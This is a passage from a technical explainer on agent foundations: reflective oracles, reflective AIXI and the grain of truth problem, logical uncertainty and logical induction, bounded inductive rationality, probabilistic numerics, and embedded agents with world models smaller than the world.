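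AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, but AIXI itself is not, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains its own computation or a second AIXI. Solomonoff induction has the same limitation. AIXI might still predict a second AIXI well, but it is no longer guaranteed to.

### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists had met this difficulty before. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule and choose the best response to those beliefs. They proved that the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The proof requires each player's prior to give positive probability, however small, to what the others will actually do. This condition, which they called a grain of truth, is a form of realizability, the assumption that the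 true process is among the agent's hypotheses.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small case that meets the condition. In each round of a prisoner's dilemma, two players cooperate or defect. Each gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and will then defect forever. The best response to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs can include the other's actual strategy.

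But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be on their list. Adding that response to the list changes the other player's beliefs and therefore the other player's best response, which may now be missing too. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

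### A program that contradicts its own prediction

Any solution has to deal with programs like this one, which asks what it will return and then returns the opposite:

```
contrary() = if oracle(contrary, 0.5) then 0 else 1
```

If `oracle` always returned yes, meaning that `contrary` probably returns 1, it would be wrong, because `contrary` would then always return 0. Always returning no would also be wrong, because `contrary` would then always return 1.

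A reflective oracle is an imagined device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves consult it. In the definition by Fallenstein and colleagues, it takes a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1, and answers the question "Is the probability that M returns 1 greater than p?" For every M that halts with probability one and returns 0 or 1:

- If P(M returns 1) > p, the oracle answers yes with probability 1.
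- If P(M returns 1) < p, the oracle answers no with probability 1.
- If P(M returns 1) = p, the oracle may answer at random, with any fixed probability of yes.

The random answers are independent, even when a program asks the same question twice.

Let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes to `contrary`. Then `contrary` returns 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were above 0.5, the first rule would make a equal to 1, so 1 − a would be 0. If 1 − a were below 0.5, the second rule would make a equal to 0, so 1 − a would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so a must be exactly 0.5. The oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability, and the program returns 0 and 1 equally often. If the threshold were 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70 per cent of the time.

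An agent can still use the oracle to find a program's output probability to any precision, by asking about 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and so on. It can't tell whether the probability exactly equals a number it has asked about. A program would need to know this to make the oracle contradict itself.

These rules do not always determine the oracle's answer. For example, a program might do whatever the oracle predicts, returning 1 if the oracle answers yes and 0 if it answers no. The oracle would then be correct if it always answered yes, always answered no, or answered yes half the time.

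### Why a reflective oracle exists

The program `contrary` shows how the proof works. If the oracle says yes with a probability below 0.5, the rules require it to always say yes. If the probability is above 0.5, they require it to never say yes. At exactly 0.5, they allow any probability. A graph of the required probability against the actual one is a line along the top, a vertical drop at 0.5, and a line along the bottom. The diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, crosses the graph on the vertical drop. If the oracle couldn't randomise, the diagonal would pass through a gap at 0.5.

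Fallenstein and colleagues apply this idea to every program at once. Imagine an infinite table that lists, for each question, the probability that the oracle says yes and, for each state of each program, the probability that the program will eventually return 1. The table can start with arbitrary numbers. It is then revised as follows:

- The oracle's entries follow the three rules, using the program probabilities in the old table.
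- A program that has halted gets the value it returned.
- A program about to take an ordinary step gets the old value of its next state.
- A program about to toss a coin or consult the oracle gets the average of the old values of its two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

A table that is one of its own permitted revisions describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists. The theorem requires every table to have at least one permitted revision, any mixture of two permitted revisions to be permitted, and the limit of a sequence of permitted revisions to be permitted. The second requirement holds because the oracle may give any probability of yes when P(M returns 1) equals p. The proof gives no method for finding a reflective oracle.

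### Choosing with an oracle

An agent with two actions can find the better one by asking a single question. Suppose Alice gets a utility of 1 if she meets Bob and 0 if she doesn't, and likes both bars equally. Fallenstein and colleagues give the agent a program that returns 1 with probability

(EU(first bar) − EU(second bar) + 1) / 2.

This probability is above one half exactly when the first bar has the higher expected utility. Alice asks the oracle whether it is above one half and goes to the first bar if the answer is yes. The oracle can answer at random only if the two bars have equal expected utility.

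For Alice, the formula simplifies to the probability that Bob goes to the first bar. Bob has the same utilities, so his simplifies to the probability that Alice goes there. Three pairs of answers are consistent:

| Chance that Alice goes to the first bar | Chance that Bob does | Chance that they meet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three are Nash equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium whenever their oracle is reflective. They also prove that for any Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. The agents don't need a list of players, because each treats the others as ordinary parts of a world program.

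The theorem does not determine which bar Alice and Bob will choose, or even whether they will meet. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their reflective oracle, and the definition of a reflective oracle does not favour those that lead to a good outcome for them.

### Cutting off the regress or closing it

Nested queries and reflective oracles differ more sharply if Bob wants to avoid Alice while she wants to meet him. Suppose each agent picks the best response to the other agent it imagines, and Bob goes to the first bar when he imagines nobody. If Alice imagines this Bob, she goes there too. If Bob imagines this Alice, he goes to the second bar, and if Alice imagines him doing so, she follows. If Bob imagines her following, he goes back to the first bar. At any depth, adding one level of reasoning for each agent switches both of their choices. With a reflective oracle, the only consistent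 answer is that each chooses between the bars at random with equal probability. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this game to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups is poisoned by reasoning about what his opponent thinks he thinks.

A nested query can finish because it stops at a depth the modeller chooses. It can also select one outcome where a reflective oracle allows several. In the original meeting game, the agents' small shared leaning toward the first bar leads both of them there, but each agent underestimates how deeply the other reasons. A reflective oracle gives both agents correct beliefs about each other, but it is uncomputable and its choice among equilibria is arbitrary. Bounded nesting is probably the better model of people, while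 a reflective oracle is more useful for asking what two equally capable agents could consistently believe.

### AIXI among its equals

In 2015, Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor used a reflective oracle to define reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include worlds with other agents like it. Its hypotheses are programs that can consult the oracle, and reflective AIXI is itself such a program.

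This requires the oracle to handle programs that might never halt. For example, the earlier program returns "rain" with probability 0.4, returns "no rain" with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. Under an extended definition, the oracle treats it as returning "rain" with some fixed probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and "no rain" otherwise. The agent's credences then add up to 1, although the oracle divides the missing 0.1 arbitrarily.

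Leike and colleagues used this construction to solve the grain of truth problem. They considered all strategies that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can compute. This class includes every ordinary computable strategy and, for a wide range of priors, a best response to beliefs about the class itself. Deterministic best responses always exist, but they are typically outside the class. The best responses inside it consult the oracle when two actions are equally good, so they may choose at random.

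They also showed that some reflective oracle is computable in the limit. Their algorithm lists all questions and works in stages. At each stage it adds one more question, makes its answers more precise, and runs the programs involved for one more step to check that the answers are consistent so far. If it can't continue consistently, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. It revises each answer only finitely often, so every answer converges. But the algorithm doesn't indicate when an answer is close to its final value, and no reflective oracle can be computed outright.

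### Do such agents learn to play well?

Agents with a grain of truth may still play badly if they don't know what game they are in. Suppose one player wins a round when two coins match and the other wins when they differ. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. Each could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But Leike and colleagues show that a player's prior can make the player nearly certain that any departure from its routine will bring zero reward forever, so it never experiments and never discovers its mistake.

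Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts as if it were true for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents do this, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches 1. The agents may still have false beliefs about situations they never enter, so they can end up in a weaker kind of equilibrium.

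Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, report that the 2016 paper did not fully prove the case Kalai and Lehrer had asked about, in which the players know the game and simply play their best responses. The new paper proves this case and corrects the earlier claim that the players must know that the others are Bayesian. In the coin game, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads and tails about equally often, although nobody tells them to randomise.

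This is consistent with John Nachbar's theorem that no class of strategies can satisfy four plausible conditions at once, because the oracle's class violates one of them. That condition requires every randomised strategy to have a deterministic stand-in within the class, which takes only actions that the randomised strategy would take with at least some minimum probability. The oracle's class contains a strategy that goes through a list of all programs and, at step t, does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for program t. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on that list, so this strategy does the opposite of each one at some step, and none of them can be its stand-in.

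Dean Foster and Peyton Young raise a harder problem for applying the result. Adding a small random number from a continuous range to each payoff means that two actions almost never have exactly equal value. Rational players then never randomise, and in the coin game they can't all learn to predict one another. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players consider only payoffs that programs can specify, which excludes arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. This answers the mathematical objection, but it is hard to see why real players' estimates should balance so precisely.

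The proofs also assume that all players share one oracle. If Alice's oracle favoured the first bar and Bob's the second, both oracles could be consistent, yet Alice and Bob would never meet. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for separate players. They consider it more reasonable when an agent predicts itself, and suggest it might also suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

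### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts its percepts but treats its actions as coming from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct way to change this, which they call joint AIXI. It uses Solomonoff induction to predict the whole history, including its own actions. But no program among its hypotheses generates these actions, so Wyeth and Hutter ask how well it predicts in the worst case, when an adversary chooses them.

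Joint AIXI's belief can fail in a world where each percept copies the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the correct copy keeps dropping below a fixed level less than 1. Ordinary AIXI's belief does not fail in this way. The failure arises partly because joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1, since some programs stop printing. Rescaling them to add up to 1 makes the agent eventually predict correctly in every deterministic world, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether this extends to worlds that involve chance, and whether joint AIXI would ever choose the action sequences that cause the failure.

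Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023. It keeps separate beliefs about the world and about its own strategy. AIXI searches through all its possible future actions, whereas Self-AIXI chooses the next action that looks best if it then behaves as it expects to. Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's strategy was among its hypotheses, and Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct a case where this is true.

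An agent that plans this way can miss a good option because it wrongly predicts its own later actions. Suppose it gains 10 by entering a café and ordering, and loses 1 by entering and leaving without ordering. If it gives itself only a 1 per cent chance of ordering once inside, the expected value of entering is 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 1, or −0.89. It therefore stays outside and never learns that it would have ordered. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of planning steps, such an agent can fail to find the best response if the world and the programming language used to measure the length of hypotheses are unfavourable. This disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues about when Self-AIXI learns to act optimally.

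### Similar agents as evidence about each other

Meulemans and colleagues combine the agent and its surroundings in a single program, which they call a universe. Their embedded agent holds beliefs about which universe it is in and predicts its own actions along with its percepts. It can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, as evidential decision theory recommends.

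In one round of the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that gives probability c to the other player making the same choice expects 0.75c from cooperating and 0.25c + (1 − c) from defecting. Cooperating is better when c is above 2/3, so an agent that believes it is facing its twin will cooperate. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues follow causal decision theory and defect even against a copy of themselves.

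A preference for short programs makes such similarities more credible. If both players use the same 1,000-bit strategy, describing them takes slightly more than 1,000 bits, while two unrelated strategies of that length take 2,000. Identical players therefore get far more prior weight than they would if each strategy were drawn separately. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior always links the agent's strategy to its environment to some degree, whatever the programming language.

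They also prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is close to the best response to its own beliefs. The result is limited because, although the agents come to predict actual events correctly, an agent that never defects gets no direct test of its belief that its twin would defect if it did. Convergence to an equilibrium based on the true similarities between agents requires further conditions.

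### Versions that need less computation

The fixed point becomes computable if the agents can ask only a limited set of questions. Fallenstein and colleagues consider n questions about programs that each consult the oracle at most B times, and only on those same questions. They construct a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, in which any Nash equilibrium gives a consistent set of answers. For `contrary`, the game has three players. Standard algorithms can search for an equilibrium, though none is known to be fast for every large game.

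Meulemans and colleagues limit the number of queries in a different way. Their reflective universal inductor is a weighted mixture of programs that can query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. They prove that such a mixture exists for any prior in a broad class, but not that it is unique.

| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent can ask about | The output of any program | The next bit predicted by the mixture |
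| Programs that never halt | The oracle divides the missing probability arbitrarily | The missing probability is left out |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
| Questions per output bit | Unlimited | A number fixed before the first question |
| Planning | Unlimited horizon | A finite number of steps, with approximate values |

Agents that use the inductor still converge to an approximate subjective equilibrium if they plan further ahead and more accurately as time passes. The limit applies only to questions put to the oracle. The programs may compute for any length of time between questions, and the oracle remains an idealisation.

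A real agent has to act before such calculations finish, so it needs credences about programs it has not finished running. Logical induction addresses this problem. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, but they regard its assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious limitation. They point out that it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. It would gain nothing from one obvious improvement, making its own code faster.

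## Can a probabilistic program express uncertainty about a computation it has not run?

In April 2015, two members of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, disagreed about whether probabilistic programming already gives an agent credences about unfinished computations. In *Limited agents need approximate induction*, Manfred (2015) had asked how an agent with limited computing power could keep the virtues of Solomonoff induction. He commented that it would be nice to combine induction with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as the output of a program not yet run. The other member, jacob_cannell, replied that somebody had done or was doing this, and pointed him to probabilistic programming.

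Manfred objected that probabilistic programming gives distributions to programs that contain random variables, while logical uncertainty needs distributions for programs that contain none. His example was the last digit of the googolth prime number, where a googol is 10¹⁰⁰:

```
last_digit() = nth_prime(10^100) mod 10
```

Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, because any larger number with a different last digit is divisible by 2 or 5. The four endings are about equally common among primes. Manfred argued that a language that handled logical uncertainty would return each of the four digits with probability 1/4 for this program. An existing language would return one digit with probability 1, because the program makes no random choices and so has only one trace. It might never finish, because the obvious way to run the program is to count primes up to a number with 103 digits.

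jacob_cannell answered that code and data are interchangeable. A probabilistic program can fill an interpreter's instructions with random values and so hold a distribution over programs. That is true, and the Solomonoff query in the previous section does something similar. But it expresses uncertainty about which program is running, and Manfred knew which program he was asking about. jacob_cannell also thought that the prime example was within the theoretical reach of a probabilistic logic program, although approximation would have to do all the work because there were no observations to condition on. He doubted that any existing inference engine would help much.

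### Why a coherent agent already knows the answer

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two reasons someone might not know the output of a computer running a known algorithm. The input may depend on a coin toss they didn't see, or they may know the input but not have had time to work out the result, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. They can remove the first kind of uncertainty by looking at the coin and the second by thinking.

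The probability axioms do not allow uncertainty about the result of a deterministic computation, even one that has not been run. If A implies B, the axioms require the credence in B to be at least as high as the credence in A. Suppose the googolth prime ends in 7. In logic, an implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the googolth prime ends in 7. A coherent agent must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. By the same argument, it must have credence 1 in every logical consequence of what it is certain of. This requirement is called logical omniscience, and the statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

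Conditioning therefore can't represent what an agent learns by thinking for longer. Suppose the computer finishes and prints 7. A coherent agent gave this result probability 1 beforehand, so for any hypothesis H, Bayes' rule gives 1 × P(H) / 1, which is P(H) again. Philosophers of science call a related puzzle the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had measured an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general relativity explained it, and physicists counted the explanation as strong support for the theory. A coherent agent could not have gained confidence this way, because it would already have been certain of the orbit and known what the theory implied.

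The Dutch book argument has the same excessive requirement. A bookmaker who has calculated that the prime ends in 7 can sell a bet that is sure to lose to anyone with credence 1/4 that it ends in 3. Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that such a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes that we can't expect estimates made with limited computation to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation.

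Some people think the sensible-looking credence is a mistake. In another LessWrong post, *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, a robot has ten seconds to guess the last digit of the trillionth prime and gets a cookie if it is right. A commenter objected that the right answer is 3. That is correct, but the robot can't work it out in ten seconds and still has to choose. The commenter's other objection is harder to dismiss. Treating primes as if they were random gives excellent predictions, but nobody has an equally good random model for some other mathematical questions, such as the sizes of the exceptional finite simple groups.

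### Putting a random variable in place of the answer

A programmer could simply replace the computation with a guess:

```
digit = uniform(1, 3, 7, 9)
```

The agent can act on these probabilities. It will pay 0.20 for a bet that returns 1 if the digit is 7, but not 0.30. If it learns from a reliable source that the digit isn't 1, conditioning raises the probability of each of the other three digits to 1/3.

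The trouble starts when the agent also has beliefs about related facts. The square of the prime ends in 1 if the prime ends in 1 or 9, and in 9 if the prime ends in 3 or 7. Suppose the programmer ignores this and adds a separate guess:

```
square = uniform(1, 9)
```

The program now gives probability 1/8 to an impossible outcome, in which the prime ends in 3 and its square ends in 1. The agent would pay up to 0.125 for a bet that can't win. If the agent learned that the square ends in 9, its credence that the prime ends in 3 would stay at 1/4, when it should rise to 1/2. Writing `square = digit * digit mod 10` instead corrects both errors.

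But someone has to notice a link before writing it into the program, and the number of links is unlimited. A program that contained all of them would contain the link from the definition of a prime to the digit itself, which would make the agent omniscient again. An agent with limited time has to work with some of the links and add others as it finds them.

Adding a link by conditioning works in the example of the square, but it can go badly wrong elsewhere. In that example, the two separate guesses give eight equally likely combinations, and conditioning on the link leaves four, so each ending of the prime still has probability 1/4. Now take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program gives the conjecture a credence of 1/2, and gives each of ten enormous even numbers a separate credence of 1/2 of being such a sum. The agent then notices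 that the conjecture implies all ten claims, and the program conditions on this. It keeps runs in which the conjecture is true only if all ten draws also came out true, which leaves those runs a total weight of 1/2 × 1/2¹⁰. Runs in which the conjecture is false keep their weight of 1/2. The credence in the conjecture falls to 1/1,025, although the agent hasn't checked any of the numbers. Noticing ten more such consequences would reduce it to about one in a million.

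A better prior would have made the ten claims depend on the conjecture from the start, but an agent can't build in links it hasn't thought of. Garrabrant and colleagues note that various authors since Ian Hacking in 1967 have proposed relaxing the probability axioms until someone proves the implication. That proposal doesn't settle what the credences should be before the proof.

### Patterns across many sentences

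*Inductive Coherence* (2016) answers part of this question by looking at whole sequences of sentences. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, and that a proof of this exists for each input. An inductively coherent agent has a credence for each possible output on input n. When n is large, the agent's three credences at stage n of its reasoning add up to nearly 1, even if running the program would take far longer than n stages.

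The agent's credence in a contradiction must also approach 0. And if a fast program lists sentences that each provably imply the next, the agent's credence in the nth sentence at stage n must approach a limit. Manfred chose 1/4 because of how often similar sentences are true, but none of the conditions involves that frequency.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues derive both kinds of good behaviour from one requirement, which resembles immunity to Dutch books. They treat credences as prices for shares, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day the agent sets a price for every sentence in a formal language that can express claims about the outputs of programs, such as the language of arithmetic. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish everything with a proof of at most n characters.

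Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the agent's prices. A trader's computing time on day n must be at most polynomial in n, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices. We value its holdings each day under every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the agent if these values, across all days, are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is an agent that no such trader exploits.

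If an agent priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day, each paying $1 if the sentence is true. The trader would risk a fixed sum before the theorem was proved and gain 50 cents a day afterwards. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is provable, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are together worth at least $10, because every labelling consistent with the theorem makes at least one of A and B true.

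The requirement allows finite losses and doesn't protect against a bookmaker who uses more computation than traders are allowed. A logical inductor can therefore charge 25 cents for a claim that someone with a faster computer already knows is true.

Traders' orders must change continuously with price because some sentences refer to their own prices. For example, "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" is true at 40 cents and false at 60, so a trader would profit by buying at 40 cents and selling at 60. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price, but one whose orders changed gradually would make no trade at some price. The reflective oracle avoided a similar contradiction for the program `contrary` in the previous section by answering at random.

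Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. On day n, their algorithm takes the first n programs from a list of all traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into one trader, giving less weight to later ones. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain only a tiny amount. These daily gains have a finite total, so the combined trader can't exploit the agent. If any single trader could exploit the agent, the combined one could too, so no single trader can.

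The main guarantees follow because an agent without them would be open to a simple trading strategy:

| Guarantee | Strategy that exploits an agent without it |
|---|---|
| The price of every sentence approaches a limit | Buy whenever the price is low and sell whenever it is high |
| The limits obey the probability axioms, with 1 for every theorem | Buy cheap theorems, or trade "A or B" against separate shares in A and B |
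| If a fast program lists only theorems, the price of the nth on day n approaches 1 | Buy a theorem that is still cheap, wait for its proof, and repeat |
| If the listed sentences look random to efficient methods and a fraction p are true, the price of the nth on day n approaches p | Buy when the price is below p and sell when it is above |

The third guarantee lets the agent come to believe claims before it has proved them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of his earlier ones.

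With the fourth, the agent can give the answer Manfred wanted, at least for a sequence of primes. If a quarter of the sentences "the 10ⁿth prime ends in 7" (for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on) are true, and no efficient method can pick out a subsequence with a different proportion, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 25 cents.

Reasonable prices can look wrong for a long time. Suppose one unpredictable digit of π determines whether a single sentence is true, another determines whether the next ten are all true or all false, another does the same for the next hundred, and so on. Fifty cents is a reasonable price for each sentence. But if a block of a million sentences turns out to be true, the agent will have priced every one of them at 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues can guarantee that prices match the frequency of truth in the long run only if that frequency converges.

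### Why the algorithm is impractical

All these guarantees concern the long run, so they don't determine the price of a claim about the googolth prime on any particular day. No algorithm can calculate, for each theorem and each margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any given sentence is provable in arithmetic, which no algorithm can do. One could search for a proof of the sentence while also looking for a price outside some margin after the day calculated for that margin. The search would always find one or the other, because the price of an unprovable sentence stays below some number less than 1.

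The algorithm is also extremely slow, and nobody can direct it to focus on a question that matters for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues say they did not intend logical inductors for practical use and compare them to Solomonoff induction. *ARCHES* adds that the theory doesn't estimate how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

Logical inductors also lack a property that the logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964. He wanted a reasoner's credence in a general claim to approach 1 as the reasoner confirms more and more of the claim's instances. No computable method can satisfy this and still be coherent in the limit. A logical inductor that keeps confirming Goldbach's conjecture for larger and larger numbers may therefore never approach certainty that the conjecture is true.

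### From credences to choices

A logical inductor sets prices but doesn't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices. In one example, an agent chooses between a guaranteed 0.6 and the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory's only recommendation is to calculate the digit. If that is infeasible and the digit is unpredictable, the agent should surely take the 0.6.

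Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

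Suppose that at step t the agent can take either the 2ᵗth binary digit of π or a known sum x, which changes from step to step. Following the hypothesis "take x and expect x" always earns what it predicts, so the agent must eventually estimate at least x. Following "take the digit and expect 0.49" earns slightly more than it predicts on average, so the agent must also estimate at least 0.49. The same holds for 0.499 and so on. By the first condition, the agent has to earn what it estimates. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and taking x when x is above 0.5.

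The theory also covers a choice that leads a logically omniscient agent into contradiction. One option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew which option it would choose would prefer the other one. The rule "take the first option and expect 0.5" is always accurate, so the learning agent must eventually average a reward of 0.5, which requires taking the first option almost every time.

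An agent with limited computing power can meet both conditions, but they constrain it only in the long run, so it could bet foolishly on the first thousand digits of π and still meet them. Oesterheld and colleagues say that we could not use any theory in practice to work out what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. The agent also ignores how its choices affect later decisions. When such agents play against one another, they can settle on many different outcomes, including cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so the theory is of little use for predicting which one they will reach.

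### Sampling error and belief about an answer

The agent in the garden has a modest form of logical uncertainty. Its program implies an exact credence of 5/7 in rain given wet grass, but the agent may have only an estimate from 1,000 accepted runs. The typical error of 0.014 describes how much such estimates vary between batches of runs. The agent can form a belief about the exact answer by conditioning on the number of rainy runs, just as it learned the daily chance of rain from a record of past days. If 714 of the 1,000 runs have rain, the resulting distribution is centred near 0.714 with a standard deviation of 0.014.

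The sampling error can serve as a belief in this way if the runs are independent draws from the right distribution and the agent knows nothing else about the answer. It can't for the single-site chain that got stuck on rain, because the chain's output never varies, so the agent would be nearly certain of a wrong answer. It also can't for a biased nested estimate, because more runs would only make the agent more confident in the wrong number.

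Repeated runs of Manfred's program would be no use, because it makes no random choices. But the agent can sample other numbers of the same size:

```
query {
  n = random whole number with 103 digits
  condition(is_prime(n))
  return n mod 10
}
```

About one such number in 236 is prime, and a computer can test each one quickly. After a few thousand accepted runs, the agent will see each ending about a quarter of the time. jacob_cannell was right that a probabilistic program can state this belief, and here an ordinary inference method can also compute it, but Manfred was right that querying the original program doesn't produce it. Someone first had to decide that the googolth prime is like other primes of its size. If a question has no good comparison class, such as the one about finite simple groups, the programmer would have no query to write.

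### Probabilistic numerics

Researchers in probabilistic numerics, including François-Xavier Briol, Chris Oates and Philipp Hennig, design algorithms that give probabilistic answers to numerical questions, such as the value of an integral. Suppose an agent needs the average value of a function between 0 and 1, and each evaluation takes an hour. The agent can choose a prior over possible functions and condition on the values it has computed.

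One possible prior is Brownian motion, which describes continuous but jagged curves. If its variance is set to 1 and the agent evaluates the curve at eleven evenly spaced points, the agent's best estimate is the average height of the straight lines joining the points. The standard deviation is 1/(10√12), or about 0.03. With 101 points, it falls to about 0.003.

Conditioning does represent learning by computation here, even though the function's code determines every value, because the prior doesn't depend on the code, only on the assumption that nearby points have similar values. That assumption can be badly wrong. For example, the function sin²(10πx) is zero at all eleven points, so the agent would expect an average of 0, give or take 0.03, but the formula can be used to show that the true average is 0.5.

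Garrabrant and colleagues consider probabilistic numerics similar in spirit to their own work, but probabilistic numerics addresses particular numerical questions, while a logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence in a language. If an agent estimated several related integrals separately, each with its own prior, nothing would make its estimates consistent with each other.

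## What if the world is larger than the agent's model of it?

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out that an agent could have a correct model of a world larger than itself. The model would consist of the laws of physics and the initial conditions. The agent might still be unable to predict the world, but its uncertainty would be purely logical. Most agents are worse off because they don't have a correct model.

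An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so a fully detailed model of the world would have to include the agent and the model itself. Such a model could not fit inside the agent, which is smaller than the world. Bayes' rule shifts credence among the hypotheses an agent starts with, and it is unclear what the agent should do if all of them are false. Vanessa Kosoy reaches a similar conclusion in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) by considering computing time. An agent can plan well only for hypotheses it has enough computing time to work with, which usually means ones it can simulate. The real world contains the agent and others like it, so simulating it would take too much computing time. Realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers, therefore fails.

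### A small program for a large world

People often imagine a Bayesian agent as listing every possible state of the world with a probability for each. In *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell describe an agent that would behave in much the same way without such a list. Its world model is a moderately sized program whose parts call one another. Their example, slightly shortened, computes a factorial:

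```
factorial = model {
  n      = 4
  below  = do(factorial, n = n - 1).result
  result = if n == 0 then 1 else n * below
}
```

The line with `do` makes a copy of the model in which n is one lower. Each copy contains another, so the full causal diagram has infinitely many nodes. An agent that computes only the values it needs visits five copies, from n = 4 down to n = 0, and gets 24. Wentworth and Lorell remark that one could view such a world model as simply a probabilistic program.

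The agent would update its beliefs by passing messages between neighbouring parts of the model. Wentworth and Lorell expect most messages to die out quickly, since the agent learns nothing about the price of petrol from seeing a bird fly past the office. But some evidence has to reach distant parts of the model. If an agent discovers that its rain sensor has been broken all year, it must revise everything it inferred from the readings. Wentworth and Lorell say the exact algorithm for large models is an open problem.

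Most variables in the model are latent, meaning the agent never observes them directly. Things with bark also tend to have leaves and roots, and a single latent variable for whether something is a tree can explain these correlations compactly. An arbitrary distribution over ten yes-or-no traits takes 1,023 numbers, but 21 are enough if the traits are independent once the agent knows whether the thing is a tree.

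Observations do not determine which latent variables to use. One program might predict tomorrow's weather by learning a daily chance of rain from past records. Another could calculate the same predictions directly from the number of rainy days, without a latent variable for the chance of rain. The choice matters because people's goals often concern latent variables. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone wants their spouse to be happy, which is different from wanting them to look happy.

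The agent can also save work when making a decision. To choose between two lunches, it needs only the difference in their expected utilities, and everything the choice doesn't affect cancels out.

Storing results for later use saves more time, but the stored results can become inconsistent. Suppose an agent sees wet grass, raises its credence in rain to 0.71, and stores a high credence that the river has risen. It then learns that the sprinkler ran. If it lowers its credence in rain to 0.2 without recalculating its credence about the river, the stored credence will be too high given the new credence in rain. The stored values of intermediate goals can go out of date in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell suggest checking them locally, by testing whether each value equals the immediate utility plus the expected value of what follows.

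### Which worlds compress?

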